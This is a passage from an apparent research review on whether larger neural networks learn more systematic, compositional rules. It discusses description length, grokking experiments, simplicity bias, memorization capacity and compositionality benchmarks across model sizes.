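A newer definition separates compositionality from length even more clearly. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, compare the best model of a whole object with the best models of its parts. If m_a and m_b are the models of two parts and m_x is the model of the whole, the new structure that appears when the parts come together is

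$$K(m_x\mid m_a,m_b)$$

Here a model is the part of the shortest two-part code that describes structure, leaving out the random details. A file containing two unrelated computer programs has plenty of structure, but combining the programs adds none. If two programs repeat the same block of code, the shortest description of both defines that block once and reuses it.

To test the idea, they evolved strings of 128 symbols under two rewards. One favored compositionality, meaning new structure at every scale, from joining short pieces to joining the two halves of the string. The other favored total structure, measured by the length of the model. The strings selected for compositionality had shorter grammars than those selected for total structure, with fewer rules but more levels of rules built from other rules. So a model's length in bits, which epiplexity also measures, is a poor guide to how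 well the parts fit together.

### Grokking as compression

The best evidence that short descriptions go with general rules comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. These networks sometimes show a pattern called grokking, in which they quickly memorize their training examples, fail on new ones for thousands more steps, and then suddenly get the new ones right too.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measured how far such networks could be compressed throughout training. Small transformers learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12. They trained on 20% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for addition and multiplication, and 30% for subtraction and division. At each stage, the researchers searched for the combination of low-rank truncation and rounding that gave the smallest file after ordinary file compression,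 while keeping the change in training loss below 1. That tolerance is generous, but the pattern was the same at other tolerances.

The compressed size rose while the networks memorized the examples, then fell as they began to solve new problems. Networks trained without regularization, which favors simpler weights, also memorized the examples, but their descriptions stayed long and they never learned to solve new problems.

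This comparison avoids several problems with comparing language models of different sizes. The number of weights, the design and the training examples stay the same, and the network answers the training examples correctly both before and after the change. The shorter description also appears late in training, so undertraining can't explain it.

However, the training method partly produced this result. Its regularization penalized weight matrices of high effective rank and added noise to the weights, which encourages the low rank and tolerance of rounding that the compression method exploits. The regularization can't explain the whole pattern, because it was also applied while the networks' descriptions were getting longer.

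The result also depends on a good compressor. With rounding alone, the compressed files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall disappeared in some networks whose only regularization was weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When DeMoss and colleagues ran an ordinary file compressor on the raw weights, the size hardly changed during training. Rounding a language model's weights could therefore miss a similar change.

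Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, measured the complexity of what a network computes instead of the size of its weights. They moved in a straight line from one input to another and checked how straight the output's path was. If it was straight, the network applied the same linear rule to both inputs. They repeated this for many pairs to estimate how many distinct linear rules the network used.

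The networks in *Grokking as Compression* learned to add modulo 31, compose permutations of four objects, and compare five-digit binary numbers bit by bit. In all three tasks, the number of linear rules fell between memorization and generalization, in proportion to the loss on new examples. In the binary task, it rose again briefly after the network had generalized. Liu and colleagues attribute this rise to a switch between two solutions that both work on new examples, so a network can become more complex for a while and still generalize.

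*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that geometric and algorithmic measures of complexity drop together when a network generalizes, and describes this as a simplification of the internal representations. Such a simplification is closer to the definition of compositionality than a decrease in the size of the weights is.

Grokking experiments show that a network can replace a long list of memorized answers with a short rule, and that compression can detect the change. But each of these tasks has a short rule that covers every case. A network that learns the rule for addition no longer needs a table of sums, but it would still have to memorize facts such as the capital of Mongolia. The experiments also follow networks of a fixed size over time, so they don't show that larger networks are more likely to learn the rule.

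### Simple shortcuts and complicated rules

Networks also compress well when they are undertrained or merely wide, as the pruning experiments showed. Relying on a crude shortcut may also give a network a short description.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will give up one way of solving a task for another. They treat the learner as if it were minimizing a two-part code. For a solution p and N training examples, the cost is

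$$L(p)+N\cdot\mathrm{excess}(p)$$

where L(p) is the description length of the solution and excess(p) is the average number of extra bits it wastes on each label.

Suppose a network could label images in three ways. A rule based on color takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label. A rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1 per label, while memorizing a set of watermarks takes 5,100 bits and wastes none. To minimize the total number of bits, the network should use color for up to 2,500 examples, shape from there to 40,000, and watermarks after that.

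The actual experiments used altered images of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The shape of the digit determined the answer. In some experiments, the digit's color also predicted the answer well during training, but not reliably elsewhere. In others, each image had a pattern of pixels along its edge that identified its source, and a network could use these patterns only by memorizing many of them.

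As the amount of data increased, networks switched from color to shape in the first setting and from shape to the memorized patterns in the second. To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of each solution from the area under its loss curve. The predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the settings they tried. (Real networks changed over gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.)

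A longer description can contain either a better rule or more special cases, and these affect systematicity differently. When a network switches from color to shape, its description gets longer and it has learned the rule that decides the answer. If it then switches to edge patterns, the description gets longer again, but the network has memorized particular cases and will do worse on images from a new source.

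This is a problem for the second premise of the argument. Two networks could reach the same average loss, one with a simple shortcut that works on most of the data and the other with a more complex rule that works everywhere. The network with the shortcut would have the shorter description. These experiments varied the data rather than the size of the network, but larger language models usually also train on more text, so the same trade-off should affect them.

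### What the extra bits of large models hold

Large, fully trained networks could have systematic knowledge despite their longer descriptions if the extra bits store unrelated facts, which no rule can compress.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* suggests a way to distinguish stored facts from general rules. The length of a network's effective description grows with the size of the dataset if the network memorizes, but depends on the complexity of the rule if it learns one. Language models seem to fall in between, because the length of their descriptions, as estimated from the loss curve, grows more slowly than their training text. This slower growth doesn't prove that they learn general rules, because text also repeats the same facts.

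Two studies measured how much arbitrary information a network can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained networks on invented biographies and found a capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, provided the networks saw each fact often enough. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random strings, which contain nothing to generalize from, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figures differ partly because the first study measured the facts a network could recall, while the second measured how far a network could compress strings it had seen.

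In both studies, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 1 billion parameters can hold about 250 megabytes of facts, and one with 10 billion about 2.5 gigabytes. So a larger network can store more facts, but it doesn't store arbitrary facts more compactly. These capacities are upper limits, and Qiu and colleagues point out that developers typically stop training well before a network reaches them.

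Benchmarks give a rough idea of how larger networks use their additional parameters. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested 23 models from seven families, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. One group of tests covered vocabulary, grammar and meaning, and another covered recall of facts without a source text.

For every tenfold increase in parameters, factual scores rose by about 14 percentage points and linguistic scores by about 7 (slopes of 0.059 and 0.029 against the logarithm of size). Size accounted for 81% of the variation in factual scores and about half of the variation in linguistic scores.

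Grammar scores changed least. The test checks whether a model prefers a correct sentence to one with a grammatical error, and the smallest model got 79% right, compared with 83% for the largest. Grammar is the part of language that looks most like a system of rules, so this result fits the idea that small networks already have many of the rules and larger ones mainly add facts. It also agrees with Li's finding that recall of obscure facts depends heavily on size.

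But gains in percentage points don't measure how many bits the new knowledge takes up. Raising a grammar score from 79% to 83% might require learning many rare constructions that take up a lot of space, and the grammar scores had less room to rise. One of the two factual tests also measures whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model remembers more.

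An artificial language allows a more exact division between what a model saves by knowing the grammar and what it saves by remembering particular strings. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses strings of six tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 60. A model that guesses uniformly needs 35.4 bits for a string, while a model that knows the grammar perfectly and nothing else needs 20.9. The grammar can therefore save at most 14.5 bits. If a model saves 17 bits on a familiar string, at least 2.5 of them must come from remembering that string. This calculation isn't possible for English, because nobody knows how many bits perfect knowledge of its general rules would save.

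### Direct tests at different sizes

Researchers can also test systematicity without compressing a network. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the classic account of it in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They argued that this is because both thoughts are built from the same parts.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two kinds of inference about invented entities. In compositional reasoning, the network had to chain two known relations in a combination it hadn't seen, as when someone works out that the mother of Carol's father is Carol's grandmother. In analogical reasoning, two groups of entities had the same pattern of relations, and the network had to find an entity's counterpart in the other group.

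Compositional reasoning improved steadily as the networks became wider or deeper, but analogical reasoning did not. Networks of width 64 almost never learned analogical reasoning, and those of width 128 and 256 often did, but it was harder to learn at width 512. Deeper networks also did worse until Minegishi and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, so poor training settings may explain much of the apparent effect of size.

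Moderate weight decay helped the networks learn analogies sooner, but strong weight decay prevented them from learning analogies at all, even though they could still chain relations. If small weights are a rough sign of simplicity, pushing a network too far toward simplicity can prevent it from learning one kind of systematic ability but not another.

In the successful networks, the internal representations of the two groups lined up, so that adding one fixed vector to any entity's representation gave approximately that of its counterpart. This vector replaces a list of pairs, and representations that follow such short, reusable rules count as more compositional under the definition. Similar alignment appeared in the later layers of Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but that experiment didn't measure whether the larger model needed a shorter rule.

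Tests on finished language models are less favorable to the prediction. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, gave four families of models three tests of how adjectives and nouns combine:

- AddOne asks whether adding an adjective preserves the meaning of a sentence. An alleged thief, for instance, may not be a thief.
- PLANE asks whether an inference carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal.
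- CompComb checks whether a model is misled by compounds such as "turncoat", which isn't a kind of coat.

The table gives scores out of 100 for the smaller and the larger model in each family.

| Family and sizes | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B → 13B | 78.0 → 78.5 | 36.7 → 35.4 | 66.7 → 45.9 |
| CodeLlama, 7B → 13B | 78.5 → 54.9 | 33.3 → 33.3 | 95.6 → 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B → 14B | 77.6 → 12.6 | 33.3 → 38.1 | 77.0 → 71.1 |
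| Gemma 2, 2B → 9B | 78.5 → 59.8 | 33.3 → 36.8 | 77.0 → 45.2 |

The larger model did worse on CompComb in all four families and on AddOne in three. Taken at face value, these scores contradict the claim that larger models are more systematic.

However, some models may have given the same answer to every question. On a test with two equally common answers, a model that does this gets exactly 33.3 under the scoring method used for PLANE, and several models got that score. On AddOne, three models tied at 78.49, which suggests that they also gave the same answer every time. If so, the larger models may have scored lower because they repeated a different answer, not because they handled adjectives less well. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to CompComb, where the drops in score for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 are large.

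More training data doesn't necessarily bring systematic behavior either. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image models lost 27 to 95% of their accuracy on new combinations of familiar concepts. Adding more images of the combinations already in the training data didn't fix this, but training on a wider variety of concepts helped. So if larger models are more systematic, this may be because they train on more varied data.

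### Systematic behavior and systematic representation

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, whereas most tests of neural networks measure behavior. A network can behave systematically on a particular test without having systematic representations, and the reverse may also happen.

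How much a good score shows depends on what the test requires. Vegner and colleagues use three levels of systematicity that the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley defined in 1994. A weakly systematic learner can handle new combinations of words, but only if it has already seen each word in the same grammatical position. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner can also understand words in positions where it has never seen them. For example, it can understand a name as the subject of a verb after seeing that name only as an object.

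The well-known SCAN test shows how easily a task can require less than it seems to. A network must translate commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into a sequence of actions. In one version, the designers withheld up to 99% of the commands from training. Even with 98% withheld, every test command without an "and" still appeared in the training set about eight times on average, as part of longer commands. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this version requires only weak systematicity. They also cite work showing that simple modeling tricks can do well on SCAN without any structured representations.

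Passing a test is better evidence of systematic representations if the network can't pass it by a shortcut. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer such representations from success, though Vegner and colleagues think that proving they exist requires looking inside the network. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network may have systematic representations that another part of it fails to use. Developmental psychologists face the same problem, since a distracted young child may fail a test of something they understand.

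In their study of adjectives and nouns, Dhar and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to predict the right answers on AddOne and PLANE from the models' internal activations. The classifier did better than chance in every model family, even where the models' own answers were poor, and its results stayed fairly stable as models grew. So the larger models may still have had the relevant information when their scores fell.

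The internal results didn't clearly improve with size, so they aren't evidence that larger models have more systematic representations. A successful classifier also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Measuring the classifier's code length, as Voita and Titov did for ELMo, would be more informative than measuring its accuracy. If larger models represent combinations of words more systematically, the same classifier should need fewer bits to learn the task from their activations.
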